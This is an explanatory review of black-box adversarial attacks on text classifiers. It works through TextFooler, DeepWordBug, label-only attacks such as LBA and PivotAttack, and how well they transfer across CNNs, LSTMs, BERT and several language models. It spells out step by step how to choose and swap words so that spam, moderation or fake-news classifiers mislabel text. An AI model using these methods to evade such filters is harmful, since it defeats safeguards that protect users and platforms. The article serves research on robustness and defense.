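# Black-box attacks on text classifiers and how well they transfer between CNNs, LSTMs and transformers

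## What the attacker can see, and what the target models are

A black-box attack on a text classifier tries to make it err by altering its input text, without access to its code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its gradients (the slopes that show how its error changes as the weights or input change). A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list. *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (Minaee, Kalchbrenner and colleagues, 2020) lists spam detection, sentiment analysis, news sorting and content moderation among its uses. Large language models can do the same work, but small classifiers remain attractive because they are faster and cheaper. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a guide for practitioners, gives response times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for small classifiers and half a second to five seconds for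 large language models, which can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These ranges are rough and vary with hardware and text length.

An adversarial example, also called an evasion, is a text altered so that a classifier gets it wrong although a reader would still give it the original label. In an invented example, a sentiment classifier gives a positive label to the film review "The plot is thin but the acting kept me gripped." An attacker replaces "gripped" with "riveted", and the classifier now labels the review negative, though any reader would still call it favourable. In symbols, with f for the classifier, x for the original text, y for its correct label and x′ for the altered text, f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ y, while y is still the correct label for x′.

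The condition about the reader is the hard one to check, so researchers usually replace it with automatic limits. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) accept an altered text only if the attack changed at most a tenth of its words and its sentence-similarity score is at least 0.9. Adversarial examples often read a little oddly. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) alter a news item by replacing "keep" with "preserve" and, before the name Bush, "President" with "Chairman". A reader would still file the item under the same topic, but would probably pause at "Chairman Bush".

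### Scores, labels, or no queries at all

Attackers differ in what they get back from the target model, the classifier they want to fool (many papers say "victim model"). With score access, often called the "soft-label" setting, the target returns a probability for each class, so the attacker can measure how much each word matters by removing it. If the invented review scores 0.91 for "positive" as a whole and 0.62 without "gripped", then "gripped" strongly affects the score and is the word to change first. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical pattern of score-based attacks, which rank the words by importance and then change them in that order until the label flips.

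With label-only access, called "hard-label" in the papers, the target returns only its chosen class. The attacker can no longer see the drop from 0.91 to 0.62, because the answer is "positive" both times. The attacker learns something only when the label changes, and so has to use queries to find a first flip before refining the attack. Guo and colleagues consider this the more practical case because, they write, most real-world services give no scores, though they don't provide a count. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran score-based methods against the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, which suggests that at least some commercial services do return scores.

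Some attackers cannot query the target while they prepare the text, or prefer not to. Queries cost money, and Guo and colleagues point out that many near-identical inputs can expose the attacker. These attackers instead search for a text that fools a surrogate, a model of their own, and then send that text to the target. The method depends on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made against one model can also fool another. According to Yuan and colleagues, attackers can launch such attacks from models they trained on similar data.

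All of these situations are called "black-box" because the attacker cannot see inside the target model in any of them. Two black-box attacks may therefore rely on very different amounts of information. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) defines the opposite, a white-box attack, as one in which the attacker can obtain any information they need about the model.

Evasion attacks predate neural text classifiers. At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a message to get it past another. That year, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues noted that spammers could defeat simple linear filters by inserting "good words". On transfer between neural networks, Yuan and colleagues cite a 2013 finding by Christian Szegedy and colleagues that an image altered to fool one network could fool another.

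### How a CNN, an LSTM and a transformer read a sentence

Three kinds of neural network are common targets: CNNs, LSTMs and transformers. Each first turns every unit of text into a vector, a list of numbers adjusted during training, but they combine the vectors differently.

A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects short phrases. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) describes a CNN that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers and slides filters over windows of neighbouring words. For each window, a filter computes c = g(w · x + b), where x is the window's word vectors joined end to end, w and b are learned numbers, and g is a fixed non-linear function. The network keeps only each filter's largest c in the sentence. Kim used 100 filters each for windows of three, four and five words, so every sentence is reduced to 300 numbers, from which a last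 layer computes the class probabilities. The ten-word review has eight three-word windows, the last of which is "kept me gripped". If a filter got its largest value there, replacing one word can remove that evidence altogether. Minaee and colleagues consider CNNs strong when the important pattern is local and can appear anywhere in the text, such as the phrase "I like".

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes words one at a time, in order, and carries a memory from each word to the next. Three gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1, control that memory. The new memory at each word is forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content. The output gate sets how much of the memory passes on to the next step. After the last word, a final layer turns the result into class probabilities. In principle, the network can keep "thin" in memory until it reaches "but"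 and then revise that memory. A substitution early in the text alters every later step, though the gates may damp its effect. Many studies also use a bidirectional LSTM, which adds a second pass from the end to the beginning.

A transformer processes all the words together. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention recomputes each unit's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the units, with weights that depend on the units themselves. "Thin" and "gripped" can thus affect each other directly, however far apart they are. Self-attention does not itself reflect word order, so the model adds a position vector to each unit at the start. The best-known transformer for classification is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. They first trained BERT on 3.3 billion words from books and English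 Wikipedia, mainly to fill in hidden words. A user then trains it further on labelled texts for a specific task. To classify a text, the model places a special marker in front of it and feeds the marker's final vector to an output layer. RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT, which also appear as targets, are variants of BERT.

The three designs can have similar accuracy on unaltered text. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, Liu and colleagues report accuracies of 93.0% for BERT, 90.3% for a CNN and 89.9% for an LSTM. On MR, a set of film-review sentences, they report 96.7%, 94.6% and 83.6%. The CNN's accuracy on MR is surprisingly high, since Kim, whose design it follows, reached at most 81.5%. A different split between training and test texts might explain the gap, but attack results on that model call for some caution.

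Target models differ in tokenization, the way they split text before processing it, as well as in architecture. CNNs and LSTMs are often word-level models, which look up each whole word in a fixed vocabulary. The misspelling "grpped" is not in that vocabulary, so the model cannot use what it learned about "gripped". BERT splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and "ing", with a mark on the second piece to show that it continues a word. GPT and RoBERTa use a related scheme, byte-pair encoding. A word-piece model can still represent "grpped", but probably as several short fragments that have little to do with the original word. A character-level model processes text letter by letter, so it receives the same sequence as for "gripped" with one letter missing. Because the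 same edit changes each model's input differently, tokenization directly affects whether the edit transfers.

### Why image attacks do not carry over directly

An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker who knows a model's gradients can change all the numbers slightly at once. The fast gradient sign method makes a new image x′ from the original image x in one step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L), where L is the model's error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is a step too small for the eye to notice.

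Text can't be changed in such small steps. The attacker can compute a gradient for the vector of "gripped", but a point a short way along it will almost never be the vector of any word. Rounding to the nearest word can change the meaning, because words with nearby vectors don't always mean the same thing. In the standard vectors that Kim used, the nearest neighbour of "bad" was "good". Liu and colleagues say that differences in tokenization are another obstacle, because a change computed for one model's tokens may have no counterpart in another's.

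Gradients can still help choose among real words. HotFlip uses them to propose token swaps, but *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) classes it as white-box because it needs the model's parameters. A black-box attacker could run it only on a surrogate model.

The attacker still has to search the possible rewrites. If each of the ten words in the film review had five acceptable synonyms, there would be 6¹⁰ versions of it, about 60 million. That is too many to send to a target, and much of the difference between attack methods is in how they choose which few to try.

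### How researchers measure an attack

Let N be the number of test texts, C the number that the target classifies correctly before the attack, and S the number of those C texts for which the attack produces an error. Suppose that a target classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and that an attack flips 630 of the 900. The three basic measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
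| Clean accuracy | C / N | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Attack success rate | S / C | 630 / 900 = 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | (C − S) / N | 270 / 1,000 = 27% |

The attack success rate leaves out the 100 texts that the target misclassified before the attack. Chen and colleagues skip such texts before the attack starts, and Liu and colleagues also count only texts that the target first classified correctly. Accuracy under attack keeps the misclassified texts in the denominator. It equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27. Dividing the 630 flips by all 1,000 texts would give a success rate of 63% for the same attack, which is one reason published figures conflict.

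The usual measure for attacks made through another model is the transfer rate, T / A, where A is the number of adversarial examples that fooled the source model and T is the number of those that the target misclassifies. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, attacked 1,000 test texts on each source model, drew 500 of the successes at random and passed them to the other models. If a target misclassified 175 of those 500, the transfer rate would be 35%. This rate excludes texts on which the attack failed against the source model, so it can overstate how often the attack fools the target overall. An attack that succeeds on 70% of texts at the source and transfers at 35% fools the target on only about a quarter of all the texts attacked (0.70 × 0.35 = 24.5%). T may also include texts that the target would have misclassified unaltered.

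The query budget B is the number of times the attacker may call the target for one text. If Q is the number of calls an attack actually makes, it must succeed with Q ≤ B. Budgets vary widely:

- Guo and colleagues allow 50, 100 or 150 calls for film-review sentences of about 20 words, and 400, 700 or 1,000 for reviews of about 215 words. They count the calls that go into finding the first flip.
- Chen and colleagues allow 1,000 for every text, whatever its length.
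- Liu and colleagues give query-based methods 100 calls and transfer-based methods 10. The 10 calls serve to submit finished candidates, and the attack succeeds if any one of them fools the target.

The perturbation rate is the share of words that the attack changes. If d of a text's n words differ from the original at the same position, the rate is d / n, so swapping "gripped" for "riveted" in a ten-word text gives 1/10, or 10%. The formula suits substitutions, since inserting or deleting a word would shift every position after it. Chen and colleagues average the rate over successful attacks only. A stronger attack can therefore have a higher average rate than a weak one, because it also succeeds on difficult texts that take more changes. Their 10% ceiling also permits no changes in a text of fewer than ten words.

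## TextFooler: replacing words with the help of the target's scores

With score access, an attacker can find the words that matter most to the target and change only those. Two early attacks that work this way, DeepWordBug and TextFooler, now serve mainly as yardsticks for newer ones. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, which misspells the important words. It ranks them with one of four scoring functions:

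- Replace-1 puts an "unknown" marker in place of the word and records how far the target's score falls.
- The temporal head score is the target's score for the text up to and including the word, minus its score for the text that stops just before it.
- The temporal tail score does the same from the other end. It compares the text from the word onward with the text that starts just after it.
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

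DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and changes each word in one of four ways. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), substitute a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). The choice hardly matters against a word-level model, since nearly every misspelling becomes the same unknown word. The attack stops when it reaches its edit limit, which Gao and colleagues set at 30 per text in their main tests.

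On AG News, the attack cut a word-level LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 24.8% with the combined score, and a character-level CNN's from 90.0% to 30.8% with Replace-1. Over eight datasets, the best scoring function for each model removed on average 68% of the LSTM's original accuracy and just under 49% of the CNN's. However, the limit of 30 edits was generous. An AG News item has about 41 words, so the attack can misspell nearly three quarters of them, and a reader probably would not accept the result as a small change. When Gao and colleagues chose the words at random under the same limit, the LSTM still scored 89.3%, which is surprisingly high for texts that should have lost most of their words.

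A spelling corrector restores much of the lost accuracy. Placing one in front of another word-level LSTM raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 75% when the attack substituted one letter per word. When the attack deleted two letters per word, accuracy recovered only to 34%.

Gao and colleagues tested transfer among four LSTMs, which read the text in one or both directions and started from random or pre-trained word vectors. Texts altered to fool one model cut the accuracy of the others from about 90% to between 20% and 50%. But all four are word-level models, so a misspelling affects each in the same way. The test did not include the character-level CNN, and BERT did not yet exist. The result therefore shows transfer between similar models, but gives little indication of how the same misspellings would affect a model that splits text differently.

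### How TextFooler chooses and replaces words

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) considered misspelled text unnatural, so they designed TextFooler to replace whole words with synonyms. For example, the target might give the invented restaurant review "The service was slow, but the food was delicious and cheap" a score of 0.88 for "positive" and 0.12 for "negative".

TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and sends the shortened text to the target. The importance of a word w is I(w) = F(X) − F(X∖w), where F is the score for the correct label, X is the text and X∖w is the text without w. If the deletion alone flips the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the score of the new label. The invented scores might look like this:

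| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| cheap | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| but | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| food | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| service | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.95 | −0.07 |

Removing "delicious" changes the label to negative, so the word's importance is the fall in the positive score (0.88 − 0.41 = 0.47) plus the rise in the negative score (0.59 − 0.12 = 0.47). TextFooler ranks the words by importance and drops stop words (common function words such as "but" and "the") from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. "Delicious" ranks first and "cheap" second.

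TextFooler then collects up to 50 words whose vectors are closest to that of "delicious", all with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. The vectors come from Nikola Mrkšić and colleagues, who adjusted them to capture synonyms, which should make opposites like "good" and "bad" less likely to appear as neighbours. Suppose the list is "tasty", "scrumptious", "delectable", "deliciously" and "sugary".

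Two filters shorten the list. The part-of-speech filter removes "deliciously" because it is an adverb and the sentence needs an adjective. The sentence filter puts each remaining candidate into the review and compares the new text with an earlier version, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. It might remove "sugary". In their description, Jin and colleagues compare the new text with the original sentence, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the version altered so far, which would allow several small shifts in meaning to add up.

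TextFooler now queries the target with the three remaining candidates. The positive score might be 0.79 with "tasty", 0.66 with "scrumptious" and 0.58 with "delectable". None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "delectable", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "cheap". With "delectable" in place, "affordable" gives 0.55, "inexpensive" 0.47 and "low-cost" 0.42. The last two flip the label. Among candidates that flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, even if another gives a lower score. If that is "inexpensive", the target now labels "The service was slow, but the food was delectable and inexpensive" as negative.

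The attack changed 2 of 11 words, a perturbation rate of 18%. It used 18 queries: one for the original, 11 for the deletions and six for the candidates. If no candidate had flipped the label, TextFooler would have continued down the ranked list and failed if it reached the end. It computes the ranking only once, before it changes any words.

### Results on the CNN, the LSTM and BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. Their target models were a CNN that follows Kim's design, a bidirectional LSTM and the smaller version of BERT. The table gives the results for film-review sentences (MR, about 20 words each), news items (AG News, 43 words) and full film reviews (IMDB, 215 words).

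| Dataset | Target | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Perturbation rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | CNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| MR | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | CNN | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 228 |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
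| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |

TextFooler's attack success rate was 96% to 100% against the CNN and the LSTM, and 85% to 87% against BERT. Attacking BERT also took more word changes and more queries on every dataset. Jin and colleagues observe that more accurate models were generally harder to attack. BERT differs from the other two models in its self-attention, its much larger pre-training and its word pieces, so the comparison can't show which of these explains its advantage.

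These success rates depend on loose limits. On MR and AG News, the average perturbation rate is well above the 10% that Chen and colleagues allow, so many of the successes would not count under their rule. TextFooler also needs many queries. It uses one query per word to rank the words before it tries any synonyms, so under the 100-query limit that Liu and colleagues set, it could not finish ranking the words of an average IMDB review.

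On a fifth dataset, of real and fake news articles averaging 885 words, all three models kept an accuracy of 16% to 19% under attack, and the attack needed 3,300 to 4,400 queries per text. Jin and colleagues explain that the attack easily got the models to classify real articles as fake but had much more trouble doing the reverse. Accuracy averaged over both classes doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who runs a fake-news detector.

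### How well TextFooler's examples transferred

To measure transfer, Jin and colleagues took the altered texts that had fooled one model and gave them to the other two. They report the accuracy of the receiving model, so a lower figure means better transfer. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the transfer rates for IMDB:

| Made against | Fooled the CNN | Fooled the LSTM | Fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
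| CNN | – | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| LSTM | 25.1% | – | 12.1% |
| BERT | 15.9% | 14.9% | – |

Jin and colleagues call this a moderate degree of transfer, which seems generous. BERT misclassifies 9.1% of unaltered IMDB reviews, so its 9.8% error rate on texts made against the CNN may reflect almost no transfer. But those texts were made only from reviews that the CNN had classified correctly, and BERT would probably make fewer mistakes than usual on such reviews, so the true effect could be somewhat larger than the 0.7-point gap.

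They also tested transfer on SNLI, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The targets were BERT and two LSTM-based models, InferSent and ESIM. Transfer rates were much higher here, ranging from 32% to 51%. When one word changes in an eight-word sentence, a model has little other evidence to use. Some of the "errors" may be correct answers. Jin and colleagues point out that replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the right label of a pair, in which case every competent model should change its answer.

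These results give little support to their conclusion that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. On IMDB, texts made against the LSTM fooled the CNN more often than texts made against BERT did (25.1% compared with 15.9%), and the CNN was marginally better than BERT as a source for fooling the LSTM. On SNLI, ESIM was a better source than BERT for fooling InferSent (50.6% compared with 41.8%). BERT was the best source only for fooling ESIM, at 45.4% compared with InferSent's 37.3%. On this evidence, an attacker choosing a surrogate could not safely pick the most accurate model.

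### What is wrong with ranking words by deletion

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by replacing randomly chosen words while keeping the share of changed words the same. BERT's accuracy under attack was then 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% with the ranking, and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%. They concluded that the ranking was crucial.

Later experiments found a much smaller benefit. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing words while holding the permitted replacements fixed. They drew replacements from word vectors with a strict minimum similarity of 0.9, from the dictionary-like database WordNet, and from HowNet, which organises words by units of meaning. The table shows success rates against BERT on MR, with the average number of queries in brackets. "Full search" means the attack tries every permitted replacement at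 every position, makes the best one, and repeats.

| Source of replacements | Random order | Order by deletion | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 17.6% (12) | 17.0% (29) | 20.6% (35) |
| WordNet | 53.4% (24) | 54.0% (40) | 59.4% (69) |
| HowNet | 48.8% (49) | 53.6% (59) | 78.6% (214) |

With word vectors or WordNet, the ranking used extra queries but barely raised the success rate. It helped with HowNet, especially on the longer Yelp reviews, where it raised the success rate against BERT from 72.3% to 91.9%. Against the LSTM on MR, it raised the rate from 68.0% to 80.2% with HowNet, but by less than two points with word vectors or WordNet.

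Different stopping rules help reconcile the two sets of results. Jin and colleagues let the random attack change only the share of words that TextFooler had needed, whereas Yoo and colleagues let it continue through the whole text, so that it eventually reached the decisive words. Much of the benefit of ranking the words is that the attack changes fewer of them. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) removed all limits on meaning and grammar and found that both orders fooled BERT on more than 99% of MR texts, but that the random order changed 20.2% of the words and the deletion order 16.4%.

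Berger and colleagues also explain the near-tie with word vectors. At a similarity limit of 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 permitted replacements, so there is very little to choose from. TextFooler's limit of 0.7 is looser, so their explanation applies less strongly to it.

A deeper fault is that deletion measures the effect of removing a word, while the attacker will replace it, and an important word may have no synonym that lowers the score. Yoo and colleagues tested a ranking called PWWS, which multiplies a word's importance by the largest gain from any of its replacements. With HowNet replacements on MR, it raised the success rate against BERT from 53.6% to 73.6%, but used 205 queries instead of 59.

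Liu and colleagues blame the deletion, which changes the context of all the remaining words and so distorts the scores. They add that the ranking isn't updated as the attack changes the text. Their first point may matter less, because Yoo and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced the word with an "unknown" marker instead of deleting it. The second fits the large advantage of full search, which reconsiders every position after each change. But full search also takes the available synonyms into account, and the table doesn't separate the two effects.

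Replacing words one after another in order of importance may also change words unnecessarily, according to *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), which instead works on several partly altered texts at once. *Explain2Attack* (2020) aims to reduce the number of queries, which grows with the length of the text, by learning the importance scores without querying the target.

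### Still a baseline in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use TextFooler to evaluate new attacks and defences. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, reduces BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 2.0% with 13 queries and a perturbation rate of 5.1%. For TextFooler, it lists 4.0%, 60 queries and 18.5%. These figures are identical to those Jin and colleagues published in 2019, so the paper probably reuses the old results, which would make the comparison weak evidence of how the two attacks would perform against the same copy of BERT.

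In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) reran TextFooler on five transformers that classify the sentiment of Bangla texts. It succeeded on 32.1% of the texts on average, ranging from 20.6% against MuRIL to 39.6% against BanglishBERT. All five models had first gone through adversarial training, in which a model learns from altered texts with their correct labels. Without matching figures for the untrained versions, we can't attribute the drop from the 2019 success rates to that training. BAE, which uses a BERT model to suggest replacement words that fit the context, had a success rate of 54.2% in the same test.

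The TextFooler test in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) is weak evidence because BERT and Flan-T5, a model that generates text, were inaccurate even before the attack. BERT classified only 48 of 100 film-review sentences correctly, about what guessing would achieve with two labels, and Flan-T5 only 35%. TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of those 48 sentences, a success rate of 93.75%, and never fooled Flan-T5.

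Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, describe a detector meant to catch TextFooler and other attacks. It masks the words that look most out of place and checks whether the target's confidence shifts. They chose not to find those words by importance ranking because the attacker ranked words by their effect on the correct label, while a defender sees only the wrong label that the attack produced.

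DeepWordBug also remains in use, and a recent comparison suggests that its misspellings are more likely than TextFooler's synonyms to leave a text's correct label unchanged. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested both attacks on a decision model called Jev. On one dataset, TextFooler had the higher raw success rate, but it fell well behind DeepWordBug when the count included only altered texts that still deserved their original label.

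## PivotAttack and LBA: attacks that see only the predicted label

With label-only access, an attacker can't see the small drops in score that guide TextFooler from one replacement to the next. Suppose each of the 11 words in the invented restaurant review has three acceptable synonyms and no single replacement flips the label. The attacker would have to search 495 pairs of replacements for one that flips it, whereas TextFooler needed 18 queries in all.

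Some commercial services return scores, but Saxena (2020) points out in *TextDecepter* that a social-media site that filters toxic comments would show only its decision.

### Starting from a text that is already misclassified

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, got round the missing scores by working backwards. Their attack first makes a heavily altered text that the target misclassifies, and then brings it as close to the original as it can. In symbols, it looks for the x′ that maximises S(x, x′), a measure of similarity, while f(x′) ≠ f(x). The attacker can compute S alone and needs the target only to check the second condition. The attack has three steps:

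1. **Random start.** It picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there, one after another, with random synonyms until the label flips. The synonyms come from the same word vectors as TextFooler's.
2. **Restoration.** It puts each original word back on its own and checks whether the label stays wrong. It then restores the words that passed this check, starting with the one that brings the text closest to the original, and stops when the next restoration would bring back the correct label.
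3. **Genetic search.** It keeps a population of up to 30 altered texts, all of them misclassified. Over as many as 100 rounds, it mixes their words, tries other synonyms and favours the texts most similar to the original.

In the restaurant review, the random start might replace "service", "delicious" and "cheap" and turn the label negative. Restoring "service" leaves the label negative, so the attack can keep the original word. Restoring either "delicious" or "cheap" turns the label positive again, so the attack still needs both replacements. Near the boundary between two labels, the attacker can learn which words matter from the predicted label alone.

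On IMDB, the altered texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after the random start. Restoration alone cut this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search cut it to 3.1%. The table shows accuracy under attack, with the perturbation rate in brackets.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 2.5% (11.9%) | 2.8% (12.2%) | 7.4% (10.7%) |
| AG News | 1.0% (10.2%) | 4.1% (12.9%) | 5.8% (12.2%) |
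| IMDB | 0.0% (2.8%) | 0.2% (2.9%) | 1.1% (3.1%) |

TextFooler left BERT with a higher accuracy on all three datasets and changed more words. Maheshwary and colleagues' attack probably did better, despite having less information, because it could make more queries. They set no query budget and report no query counts, but 30 candidates over 100 rounds can take thousands of queries per text. Their attack also revisits its earlier choices, which TextFooler never does.

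They also measured transfer on IMDB. Texts made against the LSTM fooled the CNN in 26.4% of cases and BERT in 19.2%. Texts made against the CNN fooled the LSTM in 20.9% and BERT in 15.4%. These rates are higher than TextFooler's, but texts made against BERT transferred slightly less well than TextFooler's, fooling the CNN in 15.0% and the LSTM in 13.1%. As in the TextFooler test, BERT would have made some of these errors without any attack.

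Saxena posted a label-only attack on text four months before Maheshwary and colleagues, who believed they were the first to study such attacks. Saxena's attack first gets the target's label for each sentence of a text separately. It then combines the sentences that received the wrong label with just enough of the others to keep the label of the mixture correct. The mixture should lie closer to the decision boundary than the full text, so replacing one word with a synonym may change its label. The attack keeps the synonyms that do this. On MR, it reduced the CNN's accuracy from 78.0% to 18.9%, the LSTM's from 80.7% to 18.9% and BERT's from 90.4% to 42.3%, with 123 to 190 queries per text. The accuracy of Google's sentiment service, which Saxena treated as label-only, fell from 76.4% to 16.6%. Without the mixtures, the attack left BERT's accuracy at 75%. The method works poorly on long texts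 because the number of possible mixtures can double with every sentence.

### LBA: deciding which candidates deserve a query

LBA keeps the random start and the restoration step but replaces the genetic search. Guo and colleagues argue that earlier attacks miss good combinations because they settle the word at one position before moving to the next. In each round, LBA randomly picks one of the positions that the random start changed and puts a random synonym there. It can return to any of these positions later.

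Before it spends a query on the new candidate x′, LBA compares it with the current text c. The acceptance rate is

α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(c | x′)] / [π(c) · g(x′ | c)])

Here π estimates how promising a text is, and g is a correction based on how similar the two texts are to the original. LBA draws a random number between 0 and a fixed limit β and sends the candidate to the target only if α exceeds that number. Rejected candidates use no queries. The rule comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The rule sometimes accepts a less promising candidate, which can let the search leave a dead end.

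The estimate π is the product A × Q. Q measures quality, with a weight of 0.50 on reducing the number of changed words, 0.25 on similarity in meaning, 0.15 on grammar and 0.10 on perplexity, which measures how improbable the wording is under the language model GPT-2. As printed, the perplexity term is higher for less natural wording, presumably by mistake.

LBA uses A to favor positions where earlier changes helped fool the target. For a change at position j, A = exp(f(j)) / Σ exp(f(t)), where f(j) is the number of times a change at position j helped produce a wrong label, and the sum runs over all positions. If f is 3 for "delicious" and 1 for "service", A is e² ≈ 7.4 times as high for a candidate that changes "delicious" as for one that changes "service". If LBA last changed "delicious" and now proposes a change to "service", then, all else being equal, α is 1/7.4, or 0.135. With β = 1,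 LBA would send about one such candidate in seven to the target. In a test on MR, adding A to the quality score raised the share of accepted candidates that fooled BERT from 21.8% to 28.8%.

The table gives the success rates at the smallest query budgets, with LBA's perturbation rate in brackets. Guo and colleagues ran two of the language models themselves, Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini is a commercial model from OpenAI.

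| Target | MR, 50 queries | Yelp, 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 95.1% (13.3%) | 96.8% (6.8%) |
| LSTM | 94.4% (12.0%) | 97.8% (5.8%) |
| BERT | 90.7% (14.0%) | 97.1% (8.2%) |
| Llama 2 | 89.6% (14.9%) | 63.1% (12.9%) |
| Vicuna | 96.6% (11.4%) | 74.7% (9.8%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7% (19.8%) | 50.7% (22.3%) |

Guo and colleagues report a single success rate for all the label-only attacks they compare, because all of them use the same random start, so LBA can't be credited with the success rates. Its contribution is that it changes fewer words. Against BERT on Yelp, it changed 8.2% of the words, compared with 17.2% for TextHoaxer, the next best label-only attack.

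All three language models resisted attack better than the smaller classifiers on the long Yelp reviews, but on MR only GPT-4o mini clearly did. Guo and colleagues list a text-to-speech model as their version of GPT-4o mini, which is probably a mistake but leaves some doubt about which model they tested.

The high success rates also reflect loose rules. Guo and colleagues did not limit the share of words that could be changed. The average on MR was 14%, so many of the texts would fail the 10% limit in Chen and colleagues' tests. Volunteers gave only 70.4% of LBA's altered MR texts their original label. With this much freedom, access to the classifier's scores is no advantage when queries are few. TextFooler, which uses those scores, fooled BERT on only 13.7% of MR texts with 50 queries.

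### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the label in place

An attack with a random start begins far from the original text and then uses queries to get back to it. PivotAttack, introduced by Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), instead starts from the original text and looks for its pivot set, the smallest group of words that keeps the label the same when the other words change.

To find it, they define the retention precision of a set of words S as

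p(S) = E[1(f(z) = f(x))]

where z is a randomly altered version of x that keeps every word in S, and the bracket counts 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. If nine out of ten such versions keep their label, the estimate is 0.9. S qualifies as a pivot set if P(p(S) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is the required precision, set at 0.85, and δ is the tolerated chance of error.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the search with a fragment from MR, "shaping one great character interaction throughline". PivotAttack replaces random words with an "unknown" marker and queries the target model for a label each time. "Great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but it falls below the threshold. PivotAttack then pairs "great" with each of the other words. "Great" and "character" together meet the threshold, so the attack will focus on those two words.

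Testing each altered version requires a query, so PivotAttack treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate set is a machine, each query is a play, and the reward is 1 if the label stays the same. For each set, the algorithm tracks the observed precision p and the number of plays N, and keeps a confidence interval of all values q for which d(p, q) < β/N. Here d measures how far apart two probabilities are, and β, which is unrelated to the limit in LBA, grows slowly over the rounds. The interval narrows as N rises, and the algorithm directs its next queries to the leading sets and rivals that are hardest to tell apart.

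The search can use up to 80 of 100 queries. PivotAttack then replaces each pivot word with whichever of its 50 nearest words keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If masking random words at the start of the attack rarely changes the label, PivotAttack skips the text to save queries.

Liang and colleagues' settings leave this formulation with almost no guarantee, although they call it rigorous. They set δ to 0.85 and the tolerance to 0.9, so the algorithm guarantees, with a probability of only 15%, that the chosen set's retention precision is within 0.9 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. In effect, it works with rough estimates from a few queries per set.

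Retention precision measures whether certain words are enough to keep the label, but the attacker needs to know whether replacing them will change it. In "a great, wonderful film", either adjective might secure a positive label, so replacing "great" would achieve little while "wonderful" remains. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random instead, the success rate against the LSTM fell only from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp, so most of the successes don't depend on choosing the words carefully.

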